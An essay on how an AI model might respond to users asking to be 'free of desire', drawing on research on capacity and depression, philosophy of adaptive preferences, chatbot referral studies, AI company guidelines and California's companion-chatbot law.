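
A request to be "free of desire" can refer to the Buddhist goal or, taken literally, to losing all interest in living. Someone who agrees to the Buddhist goal has not agreed to lose interest in living, even if the same words describe both.

Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, imagines a man with a wounded leg. He can free himself from pain by healing the wound, or he can cut off the leg and train himself to want nothing that requires it. Berlin uses the example for another purpose, but it illustrates the ambiguity. If a patient asked a surgeon to get rid of the pain and the surgeon amputated a curable leg, the request would not justify the amputation.

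Doctors reduce this kind of ambiguity by explaining what they propose to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, many think of informed consent as a checklist. The person must be capable of deciding, receive the relevant information, understand it, and choose voluntarily. The programme in the earlier example includes "help in seeing the things they want as less important". All four users read this and agreed, but they couldn't tell from it which things were meant, or whether those might include their friends.

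The assistant could warn the user that some meditators have found it hard to enjoy anything for a month or longer, but it could not say how often its own programme has this effect, because nobody has tested the programme. People can still consent to something with unknown risks, as volunteers in early drug trials do, but only if somebody tells them the risks are unknown.

The experienced meditator's consent is much clearer. She has particular habits in mind, so if she also starts losing interest in her sister's phone calls, she and the assistant can both see that the programme has gone further than she agreed to. Another user might say they want to lose every desire, including the wish to see anyone. That consent would also be clear, but the assistant could no longer assume they were describing the Buddhist goal.

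### Depression and decision-making capacity

The missing premise concerns decision-making capacity. The most influential account comes from the psychologist Thomas Grisso and the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, list the four abilities it requires:

- expressing a choice
- understanding the relevant information
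- appreciating what the information means for one's own situation, including the probable consequences of each option
- reasoning with the information to weigh the options.

Grisso and Appelbaum's account concerns medical treatment, so it applies to a conversation with an assistant only by analogy. The depressed man would probably meet most of its criteria. He has said yes, he could repeat the description of the programme, and he can give a coherent reason, which is that wanting things exhausts him. But if he is certain that he will never enjoy anything again, he could recite the risks accurately without seeing that he has anything to lose by giving up his remaining wants.

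This is easy to miss because his reasoning sounds sensible. Hindmarch and colleagues quote Appelbaum and Loren Roth's warning that depression "masquerades as, 'Just the way I would think if it happened to me'".

Even so, many depressed people retain capacity. In a study of 92 hospital inpatients with major depression, 76% showed no impairment in understanding, appreciation or reasoning. Appreciation was impaired most often, in 12% of patients. In another study, 40 severely depressed patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy scored well overall, and none fell below the midpoint of the scale for appreciation. But clinicians who used a structured interview with 67 depressed inpatients judged that 31% lacked the capacity to decide about their treatment.

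Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues found more impairment in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients* (2023). Among 60 depressed inpatients in France, 30% had impaired appreciation, 53% impaired reasoning and 60% impaired understanding. Those who had attempted suicide scored lower on appreciation and reasoning, even after adjusting for the severity of their depression. These figures depend heavily on the threshold for impairment. Olié and colleagues classed patients as having impaired understanding if they scored below 5 out of 6, and the median score was 4.6, so a slightly more lenient threshold would have produced a much lower figure. In an earlier study of 35 depressed inpatients, the proportion with impairments ranged from 2.9% to 20%, depending on the threshold.

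Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the standard interview is better at detecting incapacity in schizophrenia than in depression. It was shaped by American court cases about patients who had delusions or didn't believe they were ill. A depressed person may accept every fact about their illness and still be unable to imagine getting better. The philosopher Carl Elliott, whose work they review, argues that some severely depressed people appreciate the risks but don't care about them. Others may feel so guilty that they think they deserve to suffer.

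Most sad people are far less ill than this. *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults* reports a link between depressive symptoms and lower capacity, but a few participants with clinical-level symptoms accounted for it.

Interviews with patients give a better idea of how severe depression affects decisions. In *Temporal inabilities and decision-making capacity in depression*, Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues (2013) interviewed seven severely depressed patients and six with milder depression. Several of the severely depressed patients said they hoped to recover but could not describe what recovery would be like. When the interviewer asked one man whether he could see himself in a year's time, he was silent for 18 seconds and then said he just wanted to lead a normal life. The patients with milder depression could see that one future might be better than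 another and that their choices might affect which they got.

Owen and colleagues describe the future of one severely depressed man as "normatively flat", because no possibility seemed better to him than any other. Yet he clearly wanted the interview to end so that he could go back to his room. Four psychiatrists who read the transcript agreed that he had the capacity to decide whether to take part in the research, but not whether to accept treatment. A person may therefore have the capacity to choose a reminder time for the assistant's programme but not to decide whether to join it.

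Ratcliffe (2020), in *Psychiatric Euthanasia, Mental Capacity, and a Sense of the Possible*, explains that someone who cannot conceive of things improving can be persuasive because they may offer good reasons for the only course they can imagine. They appear to have compared two options, although they could conceive of only one. Ratcliffe thinks even clinicians find the difference hard to detect. An assistant would find it harder still, because it cannot tell whether a user who pauses is hesitating or has stepped away.

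He also argues that other people can widen or narrow a person's sense of what is possible, so capacity may depend partly on who they are with. *Depression, possibilities, and competence* suggests that cues in a patient's surroundings might improve this capacity. If this is right, the assistant's replies can affect the consent it receives. If it agrees with the depressed man that nothing is likely to get better, it may weaken the capacity he needs to give meaningful consent.

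### Consent that comes from illness or shame

A man with a fever may feel cold and sincerely ask for more blankets. He understands what he is asking for and nobody has pressured him, but he is asking because of the fever, and the blankets may make it worse. Similarly, the depressed man's wish to want nothing could be both his reason for joining the programme and the symptom that the programme would worsen.

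Standard tests of capacity can miss this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes interviews with ten young women who had anorexia. They did about as well as healthy people on a standard capacity assessment, but told the interviewers that being thin mattered more to them than family, friends or even life. The researchers suggested that these were "pathological values" caused by the illness.

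There are two good objections to this. First, doctors define anorexia partly by an overwhelming desire to be thin, so saying that anorexia causes the desire explains little. Second, if the values alone showed incapacity, nobody with the diagnosis could refuse treatment, which would revive the old assumption that a psychiatric diagnosis is enough to show it. The first objection is weaker for the depressed man, because nobody defines depression by a wish to be free of desire. One can ask whether he had this wish before he became ill. The bioethicist Scott Kim similarly proposes checking whether a person's values are out of character and whether they appeared with the illness.

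Kim's check is less useful for the person who believes they deserve nothing. They may have felt that way since they were six, so there may be no earlier, healthier values to compare with their present ones.

Their request also raises a problem about wants that concern other wants. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and she strongly wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. On one well-known theory, people are autonomous when they bring their ordinary desires into line with what they want on reflection. Friedman thinks the theory gets the woman's situation backwards, because her reluctance to wash up may be more truly her own than her wish to be rid of it.

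A request to be free of desire is always a wish about one's other wishes, so it can easily seem to reflect a person's better judgement. It probably does for the meditator. But when someone who believes they deserve nothing wants a better room and wishes they didn't, the desire for the room may be healthier than the wish to be rid of it.

### Berlin's inner citadel and Elster's fox

Berlin asks whether a person becomes freer by giving up desires. He imagines a tyrant who threatens to take someone's property, imprison them, and exile or kill the people they love. The person can't defeat the tyrant, but they can stop caring about these things, and then the tyrant has no hold over them. Berlin calls this a retreat to the inner citadel. He attributes it to ascetics, Stoics and "Buddhist sages", among others, and thinks it becomes tempting when the outside world is especially cruel or unjust.

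Berlin accepts that self-denial can bring integrity, serenity and spiritual strength, but he doesn't think it makes anyone freer. If freedom were simply the ability to do what one wishes, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to wish for less. Berlin also points out that retreating from desire has no natural stopping place. Anything a person cares about can be taken from them, and a living person can always be hurt, so trying to get rid of everything that could hurt them would logically end in suicide. He offers this as a criticism of making safety from loss one's highest aim.

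It is unconvincing as a criticism of Buddhism. The Buddha taught that people can end craving while alive, and he then spent decades teaching students who sometimes misunderstood him. Someone who wanted to be beyond disappointment would be unlikely to live that way. Berlin also credits Schopenhauer with seeing that only death brings total liberation, though Schopenhauer thought suicide affirmed the will that people need to deny.

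Berlin's reasoning does apply to people whose real aim is never to be hurt again. The woman whose partner left might decide to stop missing him, then to avoid falling in love, and then to keep her friends at a distance in case they leave too. The reasoning also applies to the programme's design. If the goal is to have no desires, any desire that remains after one week becomes a target for the next, whatever state the user was in at the start.

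Berlin calls the doctrine behind the retreat a "sublime" form of sour grapes. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster made the fable the standard illustration of adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to what they can get. He contrasts this with character planning, in which people deliberately shape their desires to fit their circumstances. In a preface to the 2016 edition, Richard Holton counts Buddhist and Stoic practices as rational character planning, unlike the fox's response.

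Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, makes finer distinctions and defends one way of giving up unattainable desires. He calls it Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person notices that a desire is unlikely to be satisfied and is making them unhappy, so they let it go. They need not decide that its object was worthless, and one of his examples is getting over a former lover. Breakey contrasts this with several other responses, including three that could pass for it:

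- In sour grapes, the person changes their beliefs. The bereft woman would be doing this if she persuaded herself that her partner had always been dull.
- In learned helplessness, the person concludes from repeated failure that nothing they do will help, so their wants stop moving them to act. The depressed man's exhaustion looks a little like this.
- In learned worthlessness, the person comes to believe that their wants give nobody a reason to do anything. This is close to a description of the person who believes they deserve nothing.

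People in the last two states still have desires but have stopped acting on them or thinking that they matter, so a programme would be wrong to treat their resignation as peace. The meditator is closer to Hellenistic adaptation, since she has noticed that comparing herself with colleagues never satisfies her for long.

Colburn offers a test that separates the fox from the meditator. He thinks people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Covert influences undermine this, and he counts an influence as covert if it could not explain the person's preference once they were aware of it. Once the fox knows he believes the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, he can't go on believing it for that reason, whereas the meditator could read a full account of why she wants to change and still want to.

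The test might help the bereft woman, who could change her mind if she saw that she was calling her love "craving" to avoid mourning it. It helps much less when someone says openly, "I want to stop wanting things because I don't deserve them," since the influence of shame isn't hidden. Colburn claims only that people need to be free of covert influence and leaves open whether this is enough, so his account doesn't imply that shame is harmless, but it can't explain what is wrong with shame either.

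### The withdrawal problem

Consent to something that lasts for weeks normally includes the freedom to stop. That freedom protects people only if they mind what is happening to them, and a programme that weakens desire may also make them mind less. If the depressed man loses his remaining wish to see his friends, he may not want it back, and so may see no reason to quit. After six weeks, he and the meditator might send the assistant the same contented message.

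Satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the programme has worked. Elster made a similar point against utilitarians who judge a policy by how far it satisfies people's preferences. If preferences adapt to whatever people get, every policy will satisfy them. The effect is stronger in the programme because the assistant would change the user's preferences on purpose and then ask how satisfied they were.

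Losing the motive to withdraw is not always a bad sign. An ex-smoker who no longer wants cigarettes has no reason to undo the treatment, as intended. But they can still judge whether quitting was a good idea by their other desires, such as to breathe easily and save money. A programme aimed at desire in general could remove the desires a person would use to judge it. The problem therefore gets worse as the programme targets more desires, and it is fairly mild for someone like the meditator, who would keep most of what she cares about.

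One response is to ask whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. Breakey discusses such a test from the philosopher Donald Bruckner, who thinks how someone acquired a preference matters less than whether they would keep it after examining it. In Breakey's own example, Amy's parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make money from her. She loves the game as an adult, and taking it away would harm her. Similarly, a person may have taken up meditation out of shame and now value it for good reasons.

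Amy can use her many other interests to judge her tennis. A man who has become numb may be indifferent to his numbness, and it would be a mistake to count that indifference as endorsement. Even if he warmly approved, the programme might have caused his approval. Asking him beforehand doesn't avoid the problem, since he would be answering while depressed.

Another response is to ask people at the start what they would be sorry to lose, and to agree that losing it will end the programme. This would help the depressed man if he could still name something. But it gives a person's earlier wishes authority over their later ones, which is not always right. Philosophers disagree about a similar question in dementia care. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with moderate Alzheimer's can still value things, and that what they value now may matter more than instructions they wrote when well.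 If the meditator listed her career at the start and two years later sincerely wanted to become a nun, it would be absurd to hold her to the list.

### The case for taking people at their word

An assistant that took all these difficulties as reasons to refuse would never help anyone with a religious aim. Monks and nuns give up sex, money and family life, and many people have admired them for more than two thousand years for doing so. Many of them would look suspicious by the standards discussed so far, because they hoped to be less vulnerable to loss, could not imagine monastic life in much detail, and after some years had no wish to leave. That doesn't mean they were ill or had made a mistake.

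Medical ethics gives this objection strong support. In the past, doctors often assumed that patients who rejected their advice were incapable of deciding. Clinicians now try to judge how a patient reaches a decision rather than what the decision is, and they don't treat a diagnosis as proof of incapacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a competent adult may refuse even a life-saving blood transfusion on religious grounds. It would be odd to respect that choice but refuse someone a short conversation about wanting less.

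Depressed people benefit from the same principles. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, a paper on consent to deep brain stimulation, reports that psychiatrists have seldom doubted depressed patients' competence to consent, because they have tended to see depression as a disorder of mood that leaves the mind intact. The research on appreciation suggests that this view is too confident for severe cases, but it is fair to most people who feel low. Requiring a depressed person to vividly imagine their future would also be unfair. Psychologists have found that people are generally bad at predicting how they will feel, so a strict standard would disqualify most of the population. Some writers worry that judging capacity by a person's emotions would take decisions away from autistic people who have unusual emotional responses but decide well.

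Berlin quotes Kant's remark that "Nobody may compel me to be happy in his own way", and attacks the "monstrous impersonation" of treating what someone would choose if they were wiser as what they actually choose. He accepts that forcing someone for their own good may sometimes benefit them, but objects to the pretence that they have therefore chosen it. An assistant would be making this pretence if it told the depressed man that his true self wanted to go to the pub with his friends.

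AI assistants spend much of their time helping people pursue desires, such as a promotion, a kitchen extension or a flatter stomach. Shame must lie behind many of these requests, but assistants don't usually look into it. If they questioned only the users who wanted to desire less, they would be inconsistent, treating ambition as normal and renunciation as a warning sign. Many Buddhists would think that backwards. A popular assistant could impose this prejudice on hundreds of millions of people, far more than the few thousand patients a single doctor affects.

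All this seems right about most of the people who ask, and it is a serious objection to refusing or lecturing them. It is less convincing as an objection to asking a question first. Berlin defines coercion as deliberately interfering with what somebody could otherwise do, and a user who has to answer a question can still meditate, read or apply to a monastery. Even if the assistant declined to help, it would not be preventing the user from doing these things.

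Monastic communities also don't usually admit people just because they ask. The traditional Buddhist ordination ceremony includes questions about the candidate's health and debts, and novices live with teachers who can see whether they are eating. The example of monks and nuns therefore doesn't show that consent is enough, because their communities did not rely on consent alone.

### Soft paternalism

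Soft paternalism is meant to accommodate both sides. It allows interference with a person's choice only to check or ensure that the choice is voluntary and informed. John Stuart Mill gave the classic example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows about the danger, he may generally cross if he likes, whereas a hard paternalist would still stop him.

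Soft paternalism would let an assistant ask someone who wishes to be free of desire what they want to end, explain what they might lose, and wait a few days if the answers were worrying. The assistant should then respect an informed choice. The bereft woman might realise that she has been avoiding her grief, or she might explain that she has already cried for months and is ready to move on.

Waiting can be especially useful in depression. Hindmarch and colleagues cite a study in which depressed inpatients were more likely than patients with schizophrenia and related disorders to regain capacity within a month of treatment. The depressed man may therefore be able to make a decision in May that he couldn't make properly in March, particularly if he is getting treatment.

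How sure the assistant should be before helping presumably depends on what could go wrong. Some philosophers argue that a decision should require greater ability when a mistake would do more harm. Critics reply that a person's abilities don't change with the stakes. A student cook who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten is no worse at it when her place at chef school depends on the result. That is true, but it is still reasonable to want a better chance of success when more depends on it. On this view, an assistant could readily help someone spend less time on shopping websites, but should be much more careful about a programme meant to reduce all their desires.

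Soft paternalism is more plausible than refusing everyone or accepting every request, but it is hard to define what makes a choice voluntary. If any influence from depression or shame makes a choice involuntary, an assistant can override almost anyone while claiming to respect their autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient who refused electroconvulsive therapy out of intense fear, though it had helped before. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert thought this refusal irrational enough to count as incompetent, and appealed to what most reasonable people would think. But most reasonable people might also find it irrational to give up sex and money. If instead only force, ignorance and confusion can make a choice involuntary, the depressed man's choice may count as voluntary.

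The withdrawal problem also remains. Soft paternalists focus on whether a choice is voluntary when someone makes it, but a careful conversation on the first evening can't show whether the user will still be choosing freely in the sixth week. The assistant could repeat the conversation, but by then the programme might be shaping the user's answers. Someone outside the programme who knows the user, such as a friend or doctor, would be better placed to notice a change, though some users won't have such a person or won't want to involve them.

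Suppose, finally, that the person who believes they deserve nothing understands the programme completely. They know that their wish comes from shame, have thought about it for a month, and still want to go ahead. A soft paternalist has no grounds left for stopping them. But the assistant would be teaching them every evening that the things they want are unimportant, which their shame has led them to believe for years. A good friend might accept that they were going to give up the better room, and still refuse to help them believe that they ought to.

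## What an AI system could do with such a request

Nobody has tested a procedure for responding to a wish to be free of desire, but clinicians, Buddhist teachers and researchers know enough about related problems for a developer to design a sensible one. The procedure should let the experienced meditator begin within a minute or two and keep the other three users from drifting into a programme that would harm them.

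### Six steps and a rule

1. Ask what the person wants to be free of and what they would like to keep. The first answer may show whether they object to a habit, a feeling or their own existence. The second tells the assistant which wants to leave alone. It may also lead people to mention reasons for living, which Saltz and Leibowicz list among the things that make a suicide attempt less likely.
2. Ask directly about wishing to be dead if anything suggests it, such as feeling like a burden or being unable to name anything worth keeping. A person can talk truthfully about "letting go" for an hour without revealing that they wish they were dead, so the assistant should use plain words. If the answer is yes, it should put the programme aside, ask whether they might act on the wish, and help them reach another person, at once if they might.
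3. Start with one craving that is doing harm, such as buying things late at night. The person keeps their other desires and can use them to judge whether the change was worth making. Many people will find that this is all they wanted.
4. Prefer steps the person can undo. Deleting a shopping app for a week is easy to reverse, whereas resigning from a job or giving away savings is not, and a wish that came from a low mood may pass when the mood does.
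5. End the programme every two weeks unless the person chooses to renew it. Someone who has stopped caring may never get round to quitting, so the programme should not continue by default. The assistant should also ask about particular things, such as whether they have seen the friends they wanted to keep, because a numb person can truthfully report feeling content.
6. Involve someone who knows the person outside the conversation. For the meditator this could be an optional suggestion to talk to her teacher. If someone seems depressed, the assistant should not help them weaken desire in general unless a clinician is involved, since neither of them may notice if it is making the depression worse.

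The assistant should never present non-existence as a relief, even in a poem or a guided meditation. It can still explain what annihilationists believed and that the Buddha rejected their view. Assistants should usually rely on judgement in conversations like these, but a fixed rule is better here because models become less reliable in long conversations and hardly anyone would lose anything from the rule.

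These steps mostly follow soft paternalism, but they go further if the person who believes they deserve nothing understands everything and still wants to go ahead. The assistant can then decline to teach them that their wants don't matter, while continuing to talk to them.

### Replies to the four users

All four users open with the same sentence, so the assistant should give them the same first reply: "I can probably help with that. What would you most like to be free of? And if this went well, what would you want to keep?"

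The meditator says that she spends much of her day comparing herself with colleagues, and that she wants to keep her work, her friends and her practice. The assistant might answer, "We could start with the comparing. For a week, you could notice when it begins and what happened right before. On Sunday you can decide whether to continue the exercise."

The depressed man writes that he is tired of wanting things and can't think of anything he would keep. The assistant might reply, "That sounds exhausting. I don't want to start by helping you want even less, because losing interest in everything can be a symptom of depression, and depression can get better. Can I ask you something directly? Do you ever wish you were dead, or that you wouldn't wake up?" The assistant can ask later when he last enjoyed something, because if it asked both questions now, he might answer only the easier one.

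If he says yes, the next reply should be shorter: "I'm glad you told me. Do you think you might act on it tonight?" The system should put a crisis line for his country above these words, with an offer to help him work out what to say when he calls.

The person who believes they deserve nothing says they want to be rid of their selfishness, and gives wanting the better room as an example. The assistant might say, "If a friend had wanted that room, would you have called them selfish? I don't want to help you practise believing that what you want doesn't matter. I'd be glad to talk about where that belief came from." If they add that others would be better off without them, the assistant should ask the same direct question it asked the depressed man.

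The system could say to the woman whose partner left, "Some of this may be craving, as you say, and it can be grief too. You don't have to get rid of it this week. Is there anyone who knew you both and would let you talk about him?" In this reply, the system accepts that her Buddhist description may be partly right without agreeing that she should stop missing him.

### Whether asking about suicide does harm

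*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* combined 18 studies and found that suicidal thoughts were very slightly weaker after researchers raised the subject (an effect size of −0.13). The reduction was nearly twice as large among adolescents as among adults. The odds of suicidal behaviour were also about 29% lower. But a change from before to after is weak evidence of a benefit, because some people would have felt better anyway.

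Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing people whom researchers had asked with people they had not. They reviewed 17 studies and pooled the results of eight. Asking had no statistically significant effect on suicidal thoughts or behaviour, self-injury or distress, but they say a firm conclusion would need more randomised trials with a low risk of bias.

Under this procedure, the assistant might need to ask more than once. *Asking preadolescents about suicide* (2026) followed 194 children for a year, screening those at lower risk monthly and those at higher risk weekly. It found no evidence that repeated screening increased suicidal thoughts in either group. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* also found no sign of harm overall from much more frequent questions over four weeks, but participants' reactions seemed to vary and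 a few complained.

Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who had answered repeated questions on their phones after leaving psychiatric care. There was no evidence that the questions had triggered suicidal actions, though some people found them more of a burden over time. It was also doubtful whether people could or would respond during an acute crisis, so an assistant should not take silence as a good sign.

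None of these studies involved a chatbot, but asking one plain question about suicidality seems unlikely to do much harm, and some evidence suggests it would help. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* describes a language-based system that used people's written answers to estimate how much support they needed. It became more accurate when researchers added an explicit question about suicidality, because people often don't bring the subject up themselves. The improvement probably overstates the benefit of asking, since the system was measured against the ratings of psychotherapists who had assessed suicidality immediately before judging each person's need for support.

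The wording of a question also matters. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier work showing that the way doctors phrase a question biases the answer, which supports NHS England's advice against leading questions.

### Whether referrals reach anyone

The last step depends on the assistant bringing in other people, which current models do inconsistently. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight models referred users to a mental health professional, another healthcare professional or a helpline. It used 840 messages based on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety, covering 42 symptoms, each at four levels from absent to severe, with five wordings per level.

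All eight models made many more referrals once a message included a mild symptom, but they varied in how much they responded to greater severity. All eight made a referral in response to "My energy levels have not changed much", so the meditator could easily get one she doesn't need. All eight were more likely to make a referral for physical symptoms than for emotional ones, so the depressed man might be more likely to get one if he mentioned his sleep than if he said that he enjoys nothing.

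When messages hinted at suicidal thoughts, nearly all replies included a referral, but the type of help varied by model. GPT-5 Mini always gave a helpline and rarely suggested a mental health professional, while three of the small open models more often did the reverse.

Benson and colleagues compared these habits with guidelines for mental health first aid, which teach ordinary people to support someone in distress until professionals can help. At least 80% of the practitioners surveyed, and at least 80% of the people surveyed who had experience of the condition, supported each guideline. First aiders should not overwhelm people with information, but the models' replies averaged 358 words. Helplines typically appeared about two-thirds of the way through a reply, and after an average of 885 words in Gemma 3 12B's replies, so someone in crisis might not read far enough to see them.

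First aiders should also not diagnose, but the models suggested a diagnosis in 23.5% of a sample of replies. Benson and colleagues counted statements that a user *may* have a condition as suggesting a diagnosis, so they would probably count the sample reply to the depressed man, which mentions depression. The mention is still worth keeping because people who have lost pleasure in things often don't know that this has a clinical name, and he can't consider depression as an explanation if nobody has suggested it to him.

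Six of the eight models also made fewer referrals when the user had first described coping reasonably well with ordinary life. That may often be sensible, but it could also make a model slower to respond when someone who has been calm for several evenings becomes distressed. Telling a model to play a fictional character had the largest effect. Referrals fell in all eight models, by more than half in most, even for the most severe symptoms. The characters came from a role-play app and had nothing to do with Buddhism, but people who want spiritual guidance may well ask an assistant to talk like a Zen master. The assistant should drop the role as soon as they say something worrying.

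Most of the models were small, and none was among the strongest available in late 2026. The researchers don't treat more referrals as better, because there is no agreed right number.

It also matters whether people act on a referral. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 202 American adults, designed using an analysis of Reddit posts. All had a recent mental health problem and had used an AI chatbot for emotional support in the past year, and 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in that year.

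Most of these people (71.3%) were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. Their most common reason for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden or worry another person (62.4%), while 30.7% said they couldn't afford professional help. Only telling a person with that worry to talk to someone overlooks their reason for not doing so. It could be especially unhelpful for the person who believes they deserve nothing, because they may see a friend's time as one more thing they shouldn't take.

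A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of the participants. These suggestions had no detectable link with contacting a professional afterwards. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were linked to contacting someone they trusted (odds ratio 2.00, 95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49). This does not show that the suggestions caused the contact. Chatbots may mention friends mainly to people who have talked about having some, and all participants were recalling up to a year of conversations. Still, the link is a good reason for an AI system to name a particular person where possible and make it easier to approach them, for instance by helping to write a two-line text message.

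Saltz and Leibowicz report similar evidence from ordinary care. Among adolescents with depression or anxiety, electronic referrals worked significantly less well than "warm handoffs", in which a provider directly connects someone with the next source of help. An assistant can't accompany the depressed man to an appointment, but it could help him book one and write down what he wants to tell the doctor.

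It should not assume that people in the most danger want to be referred to a crisis service or another person, though. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone who discloses suicidal thoughts. Participants who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or connected the user to a human over replies that continued the conversation. Those with two or more signs of risk had almost no preference between referral and continued conversation. One participant explained that if she went into hospital, nobody could look after her husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. Preferences about an imagined crisis don't show what keeps people safe in a real one. But an assistant that asks what makes it hard to call may be able to help with the obstacle.

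In Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026), a therapist worries that chatbots' constant agreement will make clients less able to tolerate being challenged. People in the survey, however, said they wanted to be challenged. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the importance of respectful pushback at 4.21 and honesty about uncertainty at 4.46. Emotional warmth came last of seven qualities, at 3.99. An assistant that gently declines to describe numbness as progress may therefore annoy fewer people than its developers fear.

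### What companies and California require

The main AI companies publish principles that bear on this request, but the principles don't all favor the same response. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, tells Claude to let users decide matters that fall "within their own life and purview". A programmer might want a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, in which case Claude can object but should then try to do it the programmer's way. The document also asks Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as what the user wants now, though "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

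Both passages support helping the meditator. They conflict over the depressed man because his desires are clearly part of his own life. The first suggests Claude should warn him and then help, while the second suggests it should hold back. Askell and Carlsmith rank neither above the other and leave Claude to find a balance. They also tell Claude to ask for clarification when a request is truly ambiguous, as this one is.

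One test of whether it is acceptable for someone to rely on Claude is whether they would endorse the reliance on reflection. This works well for someone who wants code written and has no wish to learn programming, but poorly for a programme that may change what the person endorses. A man who has become indifferent to his friends might calmly approve of talking only to Claude.

The constitution is also in tension with Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm. Askell and Carlsmith warn against teaching Claude to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", because Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. According to the protocol, Anthropic trains Claude to refer people who express distress to trained personnel and to encourage them to contact people they trust. The two are compatible if Claude makes referrals only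 when they serve the person, but that takes judgement, which Benson and colleagues' results suggest models can't yet exercise reliably.

The protocol also states that Claude is not designed to be a therapist. A nightly programme to change what a depressed man wants would be a sort of treatment, so the protocol is a reason to decline it even if the passage on autonomy seems to allow it. The protocol also covers the crisis banner in Anthropic's app. "I want to be free of desire" presumably wouldn't trigger the banner, and probably shouldn't.

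The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the same two commitments. One principle is to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users, which includes trying to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible, and another is to minimise harm. In the October version, OpenAI acknowledges that its goals can conflict and says that a "chain of command" helps models deal with this. The chain ranks instructions by whether they come from OpenAI, a developer or a user. That is useful when a developer and a user disagree, but here the conflict is within one user, between the depressed man's present wish and his long-term interests.

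*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by thezvi, lists the February rules by level. Users cannot change "Do not encourage self-harm", while "Support users in mental health discussions" is a user-level default. Helping someone want less doesn't obviously break the first rule, and a user could argue that they have opted out of the second. OpenAI says in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it later made explicit that models should support users' real-world relationships. This is more helpful because it means ChatGPT should at least not help someone lose interest in their friends.

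State law is narrower. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. An assistant that talks to someone every evening about their desires could well qualify. Its operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Neither requirement would apply to someone who calmly says they want to be free of desire.

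From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That figure is easy to collect but doesn't show whether anyone got help, and an operator could raise it by showing the notice to people who don't need it.

Operators will also have to report on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, this could rule out the direct question in the second step. The legislators probably meant replies that encourage suicide, because the law also requires operators to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts. But people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a cautious company might decide it is safest for its chatbot never to discuss suicide. Regulators could prevent this by stating that a chatbot may ask about suicidal thoughts and respond supportively.

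### Would a Buddhist AI notice the mistake?

Instead of adding rules, developers could try to give a model more wisdom. Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose building AI systems around four principles that draw on Buddhism:

- Mindfulness is continuous awareness of one's inner processes and of the consequences of one's actions.
- Emptiness is the recognition that goals, beliefs and values depend on context and do not show things exactly as they are.
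- Non-duality means dissolving the strict boundary between self and other.
- Boundless care is unconditional concern for the flourishing of all beings.

Laukkonen and colleagues are mainly concerned with how future AI systems might treat their own goals. They hope, for example, that a system that understands emptiness will not pursue one objective regardless of the consequences. Their proposal doesn't cover how to advise people about craving, but it raises the question of how a model trained this way would respond to someone who wants to be free of desire.

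Their experiments don't answer that question. In a pilot test, the researchers prompted GPT-4o, an older model, to reflect on the Buddhist principles before replying to items from AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. The prompts made its replies safer by the benchmark's standards, particularly when they combined the principles. This doesn't show that the model became wise or acquired values of its own, since the researchers changed its instructions and not its training. They also didn't test whether it could tell disenchantment from self-disgust.

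A model trained on non-attachment might notice more often than other models when someone mistakes a craving for non-existence for a wish to be free of desire. If its training included the discourses about people disgusted with their own being and about the monks of Vesālī, it would have included many descriptions of this error. The principle of emptiness might also make the model more willing to revise its first interpretation. If it first thought the depressed man was making progress, it could drop that idea when he mentioned that he had stopped answering his friends.

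But such a model might make the mistake more often. A man who says nothing attracts him any more sounds close to the model's own ideal, and his vocabulary would match its training. A person who believes they deserve nothing could hear talk of dissolving the boundary between self and other as confirmation that they shouldn't take up space. Buddhist training didn't stop some teachers from mistaking their students' dissociation for good practice, and in other studies, chatbots that knew the right term didn't reliably respond well.

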